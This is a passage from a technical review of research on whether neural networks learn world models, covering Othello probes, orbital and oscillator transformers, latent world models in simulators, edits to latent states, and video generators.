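| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Pretraining raised almost every score on the line. The pretrained networks did better on shorter lines. The transformer did consistently worse than the others, although every network's top prediction on the five-position line was legal.

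In Othello, pretraining lowered every network's score for distinguishing state. Some of that drop is weak evidence against a world model, since an untrained network can score highly by making arbitrary predictions. The transformer's result is stronger evidence, because pretraining didn't improve its score for respecting state either, even though its top move was legal 99.9% of the time.

The Othello histories came from 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board. In randomly chosen games, two histories that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognising reordered moves. Vafa and colleagues chose their openings to prevent this, so the scores cover only the first ten moves of a game.

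The random labels are a bigger problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. Changing the colour of one disc gives the board an unrelated label. A network that stores each square separately, as the probes and edits suggest Othello-GPT does, would tend to make similar predictions for similar boards. This would lower its score for distinguishing state even if its internal board were perfect. The general version of the inductive bias probe can require labels to vary smoothly with the state, but the Othello version doesn't. The low Othello scores are therefore compatible with the successful edits.

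### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Many different boards have the same legal moves, and in random games the list of legal moves is all a network needs to predict the next token. The list isn't enough to work out which moves will be legal later, but a transformer can use the full history at every step, so it doesn't have to store the whole board from one step to the next.

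Networks fine-tuned to output the board often got it wrong, but the legal moves on their predicted boards frequently matched those on the true board. In another test, the transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. On the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.71. Every architecture showed such a gap.

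These gaps could also come from how similar the states are. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while positions with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that makes similar predictions for nearby positions would show the same gap without grouping them by legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs than other boards, and a board with a single wrong disc often allows the same moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues don't control for similarity, so their proposal is plausible but unproven.

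They also fine-tuned the networks to answer natural questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The pretrained transformer answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. Pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the random-label scores did not reflect.

Vafa and colleagues claim that networks with better probe scores did better on these questions. They combine the two scores into a ratio (respecting state divided by one minus distinguishing state) and report its correlations with accuracy on three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without the sign. Recalculated from their tables over all ten networks, the correlations are almost exactly the same size but negative, so a better ratio went with worse accuracy. The untrained RNN strongly influences this result because its score of 0.990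 for distinguishing state gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio reaches 5. The score for respecting state alone does rise with accuracy on the majority question, so the ratio seems to be a poor summary of the probe.

### Forces from a network that predicts orbits

For the orbital study, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each system had one star and up to ten planets, and the input listed their positions at intervals of either a week or six months.

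The network predicted new positions with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here, because planets move so smoothly that repeating a planet's last position already gives an R² above 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers tested the network with a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous states, using 100 tasks whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

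They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training examples. Its predictions were poor, but an oracle that used the two most similar labelled states did well with the same examples.

To find out what law the predictions implied, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

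Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample, which they call a galaxy. But according to their appendix, each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. Random draws from one pool shouldn't follow different laws. More likely, the predictions follow no short formula, so the search fits whatever pattern each sample happens to contain.

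They also tried o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025. Each received the positions of a planet and ten force values for each of five systems, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the estimates were poor.

### What the positions can reveal

These tests are fair only if the network's input contains the information they ask for. A quantity is identifiable if the available data fix it uniquely, and the mass of a light planet fails this condition. Newton's laws give

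m a = G M m / r²

where m is the planet's mass, M the star's, a the planet's acceleration and G a constant. The planet's mass cancels, so a light planet and one a thousand times heavier follow practically the same path. Antal, Chesebro and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Occam's Razor*, note that this mass "cannot be resolved from data". *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same example of a planet whose acceleration depends on the sun's mass and not on its own.

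Sometimes even the star's mass can't be identified. Antal and colleagues show that the shape and size of an orbit depend on just two combinations of the star's mass, the planet's closest distance to it and the planet's angular speed at that point. Doubling the star's mass and multiplying that speed by √2 gives the same ellipse. The orbital network's input also has regular time steps, which show how fast the planet moves, so the star's mass can be identified in that case.

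Vafa and colleagues drew the planets' masses from a range that spans a factor of 10,000 and left out the planets' pull on each other. The paper doesn't work out how these choices affect its tests, but the effects differ from test to test.

In the search for a force law, two planets on nearly identical orbits could have forces that differed 10,000-fold. The researchers reduced the problem by adding two labelled points from each test system to the training data, but the network could benefit from these only by recognising the system, whereas the oracle received the masses. The continuous version of the inductive bias probe used a six-number state, presumably two masses, two coordinates and two velocity components, so at least one of the six is missing from the network's input and a perfect score was impossible in that test too.

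This problem doesn't arise for the forces in our solar system, because Vafa and colleagues scaled them so that the largest force in each orbit is 1, which cancels both masses. The scaled force depends only on the planet's current position relative to the Sun and its closest distance to the Sun. The network's poor predictions of these forces are good evidence that it doesn't readily generalise using Newton's law, and much better evidence than the strange formulas.

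A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 labelled forces per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The force always points at the star, so its direction doesn't depend on mass, yet a plain network averaged only 0.337. A network that used positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its representation of each planet would change, averaged 0.544. These force results come from a single training run of each network.

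Rounding causes a further difficulty. The input of the original network divides the range from −50 to 50 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. From one weekly step to the next, gravity bends the Earth's path by about 0.0145 AU, or one bin. At Neptune's distance, about 30 AU, gravity is roughly a nine-hundredth as strong, so the bend is only about a nine-hundredth of a bin. Three successive weekly positions therefore reveal almost nothing about a distant planet's acceleration, and a network has to use a long stretch of the orbit to predict accurately. By this calculation, which neither team reports, the data themselves favour something like Kepler's method.

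Vafa and colleagues also tested orbits from which both masses can be determined. They gave both bodies masses between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the Sun's, so both moved around their common centre of mass. The ratio of their distances from that centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total mass. The results were nearly identical, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This answers much of the objection about mass, but not the one about rounding. Two bodies with a combined mass of 0.01 Suns, 20 AU apart, change their relative position by only about 0.003 AU a week, or a fifth of a bin.

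The masses of real planets do affect the motion we observe, because planets pull on each other and on their moons. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) recovered both Newton's law and the masses from 30 years of solar-system data. The researchers had built much of the physics into the network, which has a component that computes a force between pairs of bodies. *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides* (2021) points out that the Sun has over 99% of the total mass, which is part of why the other masses are hard to estimate even from real data.

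Oscillators have the same ambiguity, since doubling both the stiffness of a spring and the mass on it leaves the motion unchanged. *PHAST* (2026) explains that different combinations of mass and potential energy can produce the same trajectories even without noise, and that fixing the potential makes the mass identifiable. Even when a quantity is identifiable, a network may store it in an unfamiliar form. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network trained on motion under gravity learned two variables that were mixtures of distance and velocity.

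### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbital network's failure to its architecture and its input. Each of the 7,000 bins is a separate token with its own randomly initialised vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins start out no more alike than those of distant ones. The network has to learn from data which bins are next to each other.

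Liu and colleagues found that, in the released network, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't compute distances, and so can't compute 1/r². But they tested only the vectors that enter the network. Later layers may contain a better map, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that it can tell nearby bins apart.

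To see when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on sine waves. The gap between R² and a perfect score of 1 was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Finer bins therefore need more data. Lengthening the vectors beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped.

The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes a learned map unnecessary. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that to small errors that build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions. Sometimes the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to handle imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better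 than tokens at every data size they tried.

Yet when these networks were given a long stretch of the orbit, they didn't represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions a network can use. They trained linear probes to predict the force and the geometry of the ellipse, which they described by the lengths of its axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points along the long axis and grows as the ellipse gets more elongated. The table gives the probes' approximate R² at the best layer.

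| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a short context leads to a Newtonian world model and a long context to a Keplerian one, with a gradual change in between. (One caption in their appendix reverses this, but the text and the other results support the conclusion.)

Liu and colleagues gave every star the same pull and left out the planets' masses, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. Two successive positions give the planet's location and velocity, which determine the whole ellipse, at least approximately. Both the force and the ellipse can therefore be identified from the input at both context lengths, and the probes show which one the network represents linearly.

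An R² of 0.9 is still fairly high, so each network contains a rough version of the other description. Liu and colleagues report no scores for untrained networks, and no interventions to show that the networks use the quantities the probes found. They also didn't run the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would generalise to new tasks better than the original one.

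The long-context networks also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's. The researchers got networks to learn Newton's force law by limiting the context to two positions, a number they chose because they knew the law's form. Their result is good evidence that design choices affect which description a network learns, but weaker evidence that a network could discover an unknown force law.

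### Which method a network uses for an oscillator

Even when the physics of an oscillator is known, there are several ways to calculate its motion. Kantamneni and colleagues gave small transformers the position and velocity of a frictionless oscillator at a series of times and had them predict the next pair. They compared three standard methods for calculating it, all of which use a time step Δt and a matrix A that turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change.

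- The linear multistep method combines several past states with their rates of change, and uses AΔt.
- The Taylor expansion adds up powers of AΔt, each with a smaller weight. The researchers looked for the third power.
- The matrix exponential multiplies the current state by e^(AΔt), which is exact for any time step.

The choice matters more for longer steps. Suppose an oscillator with a frequency of 1 radian per second starts at rest at position 1. After 0.1 seconds it is at 0.99500, and a third-order Taylor expansion gives the same value to five decimal places. After 3 seconds it is at −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5. The training data included steps as long as a full period, for which only the matrix exponential is reliable.

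Linear probes found the quantities for all three methods. This is expected because the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), is a sum of powers of AΔt, so a network that stores it will seem to store the quantities for the other two methods too. When Kantamneni and colleagues made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, probes for the other two methods scored about as well as they had on the real networks.

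Interventions distinguished the methods better. The researchers replaced a network's activations at one point with activations reconstructed only from the quantity that one method uses. If the network relies on that quantity, it should still predict reasonably well.

| Result without friction | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
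| Correlation of probe score with the network's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation in activations that the quantity explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than guessing, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other methods. When the researchers reconstructed activations for a different time step or frequency, the networks' predictions shifted accordingly, again most reliably with the matrix exponential.

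The matrix e^(AΔt) is also the transition rule of the oscillator. Any accurate method must produce the same next state as multiplying by this matrix, so these results may reveal more about which function the networks compute than about the method they use. For example, the rule that predicts the next position from the last two wasn't among the candidates, yet it uses a cosine that is one of the matrix's entries. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that the networks use other methods alongside the matrix exponential.

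The evidence was much weaker for oscillators with friction. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and all three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The networks may have used a method the researchers didn't consider. The researchers had also shortened the time steps for these experiments, which makes approximate methods more accurate and so harder to tell apart.

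### Conserved quantities as a check

All these tests require the experimenter to choose what to look for. Energy and angular momentum stay constant along an orbit whichever variables describe it, so they might provide a test that doesn't depend on that choice.

One possibility is to count the conserved quantities. *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (2022) explains that each one removes a dimension from the region a trajectory can reach. *AI Poincaré* (2020) measures the dimension of that region to estimate how many conserved quantities there are. Four numbers describe the state of a planet moving in a plane, and its orbit is a one-dimensional curve, so it should have three conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the ellipse's long axis. A smooth, one-to-one change of variables leaves these dimensions unchanged,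 so in principle an experimenter could count the conserved quantities in a network's activations without knowing what any activation stands for.

A system has a fixed number of independent conserved quantities, but there is more than one way to choose them, because if energy is conserved, so is its square. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) avoids counting both by requiring the quantities to be functionally independent, so that none can be calculated from the others. Takens's theorem poses a harder problem, because a long enough window of the input may already have the right number of dimensions before the model learns anything.

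Conserved quantities also cannot distinguish a Keplerian model from a Newtonian one. The axes of the ellipse are functions of the energy and angular momentum, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the major axis, is conserved too. The network that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian could equally well represent Newton's conserved quantities.

A simpler test, which needs no probe, checks whether the orbits a network generates conserve quantities such as energy and angular momentum. A network can pass with the wrong orbit because, as Christou and colleagues point out, energy can stay constant even when the amplitude is wrong. In their experiments, adding a component that compares pairs of bodies cut the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063 but increased the drift in angular momentum from 0.454 to 0.608.

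They also trained a plain network to report angular momentum as a side task, and its average error fell from 0.86 to 0.14 over five training runs. When they gave both versions the velocities and masses as input, the side task still improved the forecasts on average but no longer improved conservation. They therefore recommend measuring the accuracy of the trajectory and the conserved quantities together.

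## Rigid bodies in simulators and in video

A physics simulator such as MuJoCo stores the exact position, orientation and velocity of every object. An experimenter can stop the simulation at any step, change one of these values and resume it to see what would have happened if, for example, an object had been moving differently. The new run shows what a network should predict when the same change is made to its internal state. Most of these experiments use rigid bodies, which are solid objects that don't bend or squash.

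The simulator therefore provides correct answers to check predictions against, as the list of legal moves did in Othello. These answers are harder to use, though, because a prediction can be slightly wrong and small errors grow over time.

### What makes rigid bodies harder than board games

Suppose a disc of radius 1 slides without friction towards an identical disc at rest, and its path is off-centre by a distance b. The struck disc leaves at an angle whose sine is b/2, which is 30 degrees if b is 1.00 and 30.33 degrees if b is 1.01. By the time the struck disc has travelled 20 units, the error of 0.01 in b has become an error of about 0.12 in the disc's position. When b is close to 2, a small difference decides whether the discs touch. The struck disc moves off at about a tenth of the first disc's speed if b is 1.99, but doesn't move if b is 2.01.

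A network can have nearly the right state for a set of rigid bodies and still be badly wrong a few steps later. The experimenter has to decide how much error is acceptable and how far ahead to check, whereas a prediction for an Othello square is either right or wrong.

Predicting further ahead isn't always a stricter test. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of network exact states from MuJoCo tasks. Each network received 10 true steps and predicted the next 90. One of them, MoSim, models how fast the state changes, and its designers specify which numbers are positions and which are velocities. Its mean squared error on a rotating body was about 0.0000001, against 0.023 for a transformer. MoSim's error grew exponentially over longer predictions, probably because it computes each state only from the one before. But on a spinning object, errors fell as the predictions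 got longer, most likely because the object eventually comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

Two further difficulties don't arise in Othello. Some facts about an object, such as its mass, affect only some of its motions. Many networks also receive images, and a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

### Encoding and predicting in either order

Much of this research concerns latent world models, which turn their observations into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set out when a model like this is faithful to its environment. Write s for the true state, a for the action, f for the simulator's transition rule, f̂ for the model's learned one, and r(s) for the latent state that the model assigns to s.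 The first condition is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state and action. On the left, the model encodes the present state and predicts the next latent state. On the right, the simulator takes the step and the model encodes the result. For a pendulum, both routes start from the same angle and speed and apply the same torque, so they should end at the same latent state.

A model that encoded every state as zero and always predicted zero would pass this test. The second condition therefore requires different states to have different encodings. Together the two conditions cover the transition rule, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg left for later work in their 2025 definition.

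To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider let the model predict many steps ahead without new observations, then compare its predicted latent states with the latent states it assigns to what actually happened. They call the R² of this comparison latent rollout consistency, and a faithful model scores 100% however many steps ahead it predicts. To measure the second condition, they train probes to read the true state.

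They also damaged a perfect model to see which measures would detect the damage. The task was CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it. When they added noise to the true transition rule, probes still read the state perfectly, but consistency and the agent's reward both fell. When they kept the rule exact and added noise to the encoding, consistency collapsed, but the probes did well and reward could stay high. So a model can have a good probe score and a bad transition rule, and a low consistency score doesn't show whether the rule or the encoding is at fault.

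### High reward with inaccurate predictions

Researchers usually evaluate a latent world model by how much reward an agent earns with it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared reward with consistency for three systems on three simple tasks. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict reward. TD-MPC2 predicts reward and its own future latent states without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its latent states, and a separate planner uses those predictions to choose actions. The table gives some of the CartPole results.

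| System | Input | Consistency, 10 steps | Consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When given an image instead of the full state, TD-MPC2 lost nearly all its consistency at 30 steps but less than 2% of its reward. LeWM kept almost all its consistency but lost about three quarters of its reward. Ranking these two image-based models by reward would therefore give the wrong order for how well they model the environment.

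An agent that gets a new observation at every step can adjust its actions, so it may not need accurate predictions 30 steps ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 may also store useful information in the networks that choose actions and estimate future reward. LeWM has no such networks, so it must plan with its predictions, and swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps.

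The consistency scores come from episodes with random actions, chosen to cover many states. An agent that balances a pole well visits far fewer states. A low score is good evidence that a model hasn't learned the dynamics in general, but the model could still be accurate in the states its agent normally reaches. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control requires accurate dynamics. They don't claim that every latent world model fails this way.

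### True states or images as input

When a network receives positions and velocities as input, finding them in its activations is no evidence of learning, as with the empty squares in Othello. The experimenter can still test whether the network has learned the transition rule, and poor predictions can't be due to errors in extracting positions and velocities from video.

When a model takes images as input, a probe that recovers velocity shows that the network has computed it by combining several frames. But bad predictions are harder to diagnose, because the images may lack the necessary information, the encoder may have lost it, or the learned transition rule may be wrong.

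Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran two experiments to separate these explanations. In the first, they supplied the missing velocities. Across their tasks, probe error was usually 0% to 7% of the error on shuffled labels for positions, but 3% to 22% for velocities. On CartPole, cutting the input from three frames to one raised the velocity error to about 130%, as expected, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. Supplying the true velocities cut the error to between 1% and 2%. With three frames, it also raised TD-MPC2's consistency at 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8%, still below the 97.4% that TD-MPC2 reached with true states. DreamerV3 didn't benefit.

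The second experiment used no images. The input was the true CartPole state, passed through up to three fixed layers that scrambled the numbers reversibly, so no information was lost. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. These training methods can therefore fail to find the information they need, even when it is all in the input, if it is in an awkward form. So a model's failure on images doesn't show that the physics was too hard for it.

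### Telling an effect from damage

In the Othello experiments, a clumsy edit to the model's activations made it predict illegal moves. Rigid-body motion is continuous, so almost any edit changes the predicted trajectory, and a change alone doesn't prove that the model has learned a world model.

Making opposite edits is one way to separate a real effect from damage. *MultiEcho* (2026) does this with trained world models, though it edits the simulated history a model receives rather than the model's activations. Suppose the simulator moves a disc 0.4 units further right if its speed rises by 0.1, and 0.4 units further left if its speed falls by 0.1. If a model moves the disc 0.5 units right and 0.3 units left, half the difference between the two responses is 0.4, which matches the simulator. Their average is 0.1 units to the right, a shift that is common to both edits and unrelated to speed.

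Three studies from 2026 edited latent states and each dealt with the problem differently.

### A pendulum between a simulator and a memoriser

A model could follow a pendulum's path by recalling similar swings from its training. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Recovered or Memorized?* by placing each model on a scale from the best of four poor substitutes, at the bottom, to the exact simulator, at the top. The substitutes include a memoriser that looks up the most similar stored observation and continues from there, an untrained copy of the network, and a prediction that the pendulum doesn't move.

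The experiment used 35 TD-MPC2 models, five trained for each of seven settings. A linear map plus a constant converted their latent states back into observations. To get the score, the distance between the predicted and true paths is divided by how far the true path goes, and the result is subtracted from 1. An exact prediction therefore scores 1, and a motionless one scores 0.

They then edited the latent state and let the model continue. The relative error is the size of the gap between the model's response and the simulator's response, divided by the size of the simulator's response. A model that didn't react to the edit would score 1.

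| Steps ahead | Score, standard settings | Bottom of the scale | Settings clearly above the bottom | Relative error after the edit, range over settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 2 of 7 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 6 of 7 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 of 7 | 1.73 to 2.27 |

At 10 steps the trained models do better than memorising but are still far from the exact simulator. A simulator with its gravity, damping and control coefficients wrong by up to a factor of 2.7 scored about 0.59, roughly the same as the standard model. Francisco and colleagues warn against turning such scores into a percentage of the physics learned. The distance measure is also lenient, since it compares the shapes of the paths and doesn't penalise a pendulum that follows the right path at the wrong speed.

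The edits went badly, and by 10 steps the models' responses were about as useful as unrelated ones. A response of the right size in an unrelated direction would have a relative error of √2 (about 1.41), and one in exactly the opposite direction would have an error of 2.

This scoring gives no credit for just changing the trajectory, so an edit that only disrupts the model doesn't count as a success. Failures are harder to interpret because the edited states had speeds beyond the range that random actions usually produce, and the models had trained on predictions of only one to five steps. The edit might also have created latent states that the model never produces, or missed information stored outside the edited directions. The results are evidence against a transition rule that works everywhere and that these edits can access, but edits within the model's normal range may work better.

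### Does a correction last?

When a model predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so an edit to the model's representation can look successful at first and then lose its effect. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited a representation only once and followed the next eight predictions.

The experiment tested three models, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, on three tasks with image input. Only CartPole was based on rigid-body physics. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well the predicted cart and pole overlapped with the real ones. Each model was given some real frames, made four predictions and then received the edit.

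The main edit replaced some of the model's activations with those computed from the real frame at that moment. The researchers also trained ten kinds of editor to compute corrections without the real frame. The table gives gains in percentage points over an unedited run.

| Model, on CartPole | Real activations: at the edit | Real activations: next 8 steps | Best trained editor: at the edit | Best trained editor: next 8 steps |
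|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | +5.97 | +9.01 | +0.16 | +0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | +0.52 | +0.92 | +2.57 | +3.22 |
| STORM | +12.05 | +8.90 | +0.85 | +0.66 |

Inserting the real activations improved the later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and beat every trained editor in eight. The trained editors had small effects, many of them hard to distinguish from zero.

To rule out general disturbance, Yao and colleagues gave the edited and unedited runs the same actions and random noise, so only the edit differed. They scored both against real frames, so damage would lower the score. In three cases they examined closely, trained editors that had improved predictions on validation data worsened them on new data. Random edits of the same size had little effect in those cases, while the correct edit, shrunk to that size, still helped. The harm therefore came from the direction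 of the trained editors' edits, not their size.

The researchers also traced which parts of a model's state carry an edit's effect forward. One step after the edit, they restored a single part of the state to what it would have been without the edit. In DIAMOND, the later effect mostly disappeared when they restored the newest generated frame. In DreamerV3, it disappeared when they restored the recurrent memory. In STORM, both the latest latent state and the stored history carried the effect.

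These edits pull a prediction back towards what really happened, which shows that the edited activations influence later predictions. But nobody edited the activations to put the pole at an angle it hadn't reached and then checked where the model predicted it would go next. The CartPole simulator could compute the correct motion for comparison.

### Launching a collision that didn't happen

Liu and Chen (2026) ran the full counterfactual test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They simulated two discs in a box and gave a recurrent network the discs' noisy positions and velocities as numbers. At step 7, they edited the network's memory, a list of 192 numbers, to change one disc's velocity along one axis. They then let the network predict 12 more steps on its own, and reran the simulator from the edited velocity to get the correct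 trajectory.

To find the edit, they gave the network an input with the changed velocity and recorded how its memory differed from the memory without the change. From 1,024 such differences, they extracted the few directions that explain most of the variation. They then used a simple formula to calculate how far to move along each direction, given the discs' true state and the requested change. When testing an edit, they did not give the formula the memory that the network would have formed by seeing the change.

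One or two directions weren't enough, but four were. Liu and Chen then kept the method unchanged and repeated it on three newly trained networks, where they required at least 80% of test cases to meet all their criteria. Without a collision, the shares were 87%, 100% and 71%. The edits also worked when the original trajectory included a collision, with shares of 91%, 92% and 97%. Two of the three networks passed both tests, which met the standard set in advance.

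Several controls distinguish the effect of these edits from general damage. Random edits of equal size failed on all three networks. Edits meant for the other disc or for another time didn't produce the intended trajectory. An edit also had to leave unchanged the quantities it wasn't meant to affect, so it failed if it moved one disc correctly but disturbed the other.

The same four directions worked for changing both components of a disc's velocity at once, although Liu and Chen had fitted the formula only to single changes. Two discs have four velocity components in total, so one might expect four directions if the network stored each component fairly separately. Liu and Chen don't claim that it does. They found that the effect of an edit spreads quickly to the rest of the memory, and they treat the four directions as an entry point to a larger system.

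Edits to position failed the controls that compare an intended edit with random ones and with edits to the wrong disc, so the researchers don't count them as evidence. The velocity result shows that a network can store velocity in a form that it uses for later predictions. However, the networks in these tests had trained on trajectories with sudden velocity changes as well as ordinary ones, and it's not known whether a network trained only on undisturbed motion would respond as well to the same kind of edit.

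### Mass, drag and stiffness

The velocities in that experiment were in the input. Other properties have to be worked out from how an object behaves, and only some behaviour is informative. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulated world called PokeWorld to study them. A robot finger pushes an object that always looks the same, while its mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change from episode to episode. Its velocity v follows

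m dv/dt = contact force − γmv + wall force

When the object glides freely, both forces are zero and the mass cancels, so its speed falls in proportion to e^(−γt). With γ at 0.5 per second, the object loses 63% of its speed in two seconds, whether it is light or heavy. Mass affects the motion only by determining how much a push changes the velocity. Stiffness mainly affects the height and duration of the peak in contact force. It barely changes the motion, so it is hard to detect on video.

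The mass of a light planet cancels from its orbit in the same way, but here the finger can push the object. To test what each kind of observation reveals, Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the parameters directly. On free glides, it recovered drag almost exactly from the object's path in the images. On stretches with a lot of contact, its R² for drag was 0.41 even with touch and finger data, compared with 0.78 for stiffness. A probe's failure to find drag during a push may therefore be weak evidence about the model.

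They then trained latent world models with different inputs and prediction targets. The table gives the R² of linear probes on the contact stretches. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Input | Prediction target | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| images | latent states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| images, finger motion, touch | latent states | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
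| images | latent states, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| images, finger motion, touch | latent states, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The second model's input contained everything needed to estimate stiffness, but a linear probe could not recover stiffness from its representation. The probe did recover it from the third model, which had to predict touch without ever receiving it as input. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern for force in data from real robots. Information can be identifiable from the input and still be missing from the part of the representation that a linear probe can read, because nothing in training rewards the model for keeping it there.

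How far ahead a model is trained to predict can also affect how well a probe recovers position. In one comparison, the probe's R² was 0.05 when the model predicted only the next step, and 0.90 when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead. The gap was much smaller (0.85 versus 0.99) when training used weaker regularisation to spread out the latent states.

The researchers also checked whether the models' predictions depend on the parameters as they should. For example, objects with more drag should glide less far. In the model that received and predicted everything, the forecast distance changed with drag at 1.04 times the true rate, although the probe recovered drag from free glides much less accurately than the separate estimator did. In another model, trained to make the parameters easy to read, the probe recovered drag almost perfectly, but the forecasts had objects with more drag gliding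 farther. Judging the two models by the probe alone would therefore have favored the one that got the effect of drag backwards.

### Video generators and invented physics

Video generators learn from recordings in which nobody controls the objects' masses or repeats a scene with one change. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) points out that such observations don't determine a unique set of dynamics unless combined with access to the state, a rich set of interventions, or strong prior knowledge of the physics.

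In 2024, Kang and colleagues trained video generators on clips from a two-dimensional simulator with known velocities, masses and sizes. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), larger models still failed to extrapolate simple mechanics beyond the training range, and produced motion that imitated the nearest training example. Esmati and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Huberman and colleagues with the same result.

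Those failures are in the generated videos, and the models' internal representations could be better, as with the taxi network. Esmati and colleagues looked for evidence of this in three video generators, WAN, LTX and CogVideoX. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. They ran this process backwards from real clips to recover the activations the models would have had when generating them. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or pass through another.

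The probe on WAN was right 81.27% of the time, averaged over two benchmarks. The best comparable figure for V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained to predict missing parts of a video in its own latent space, was 71.36%. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

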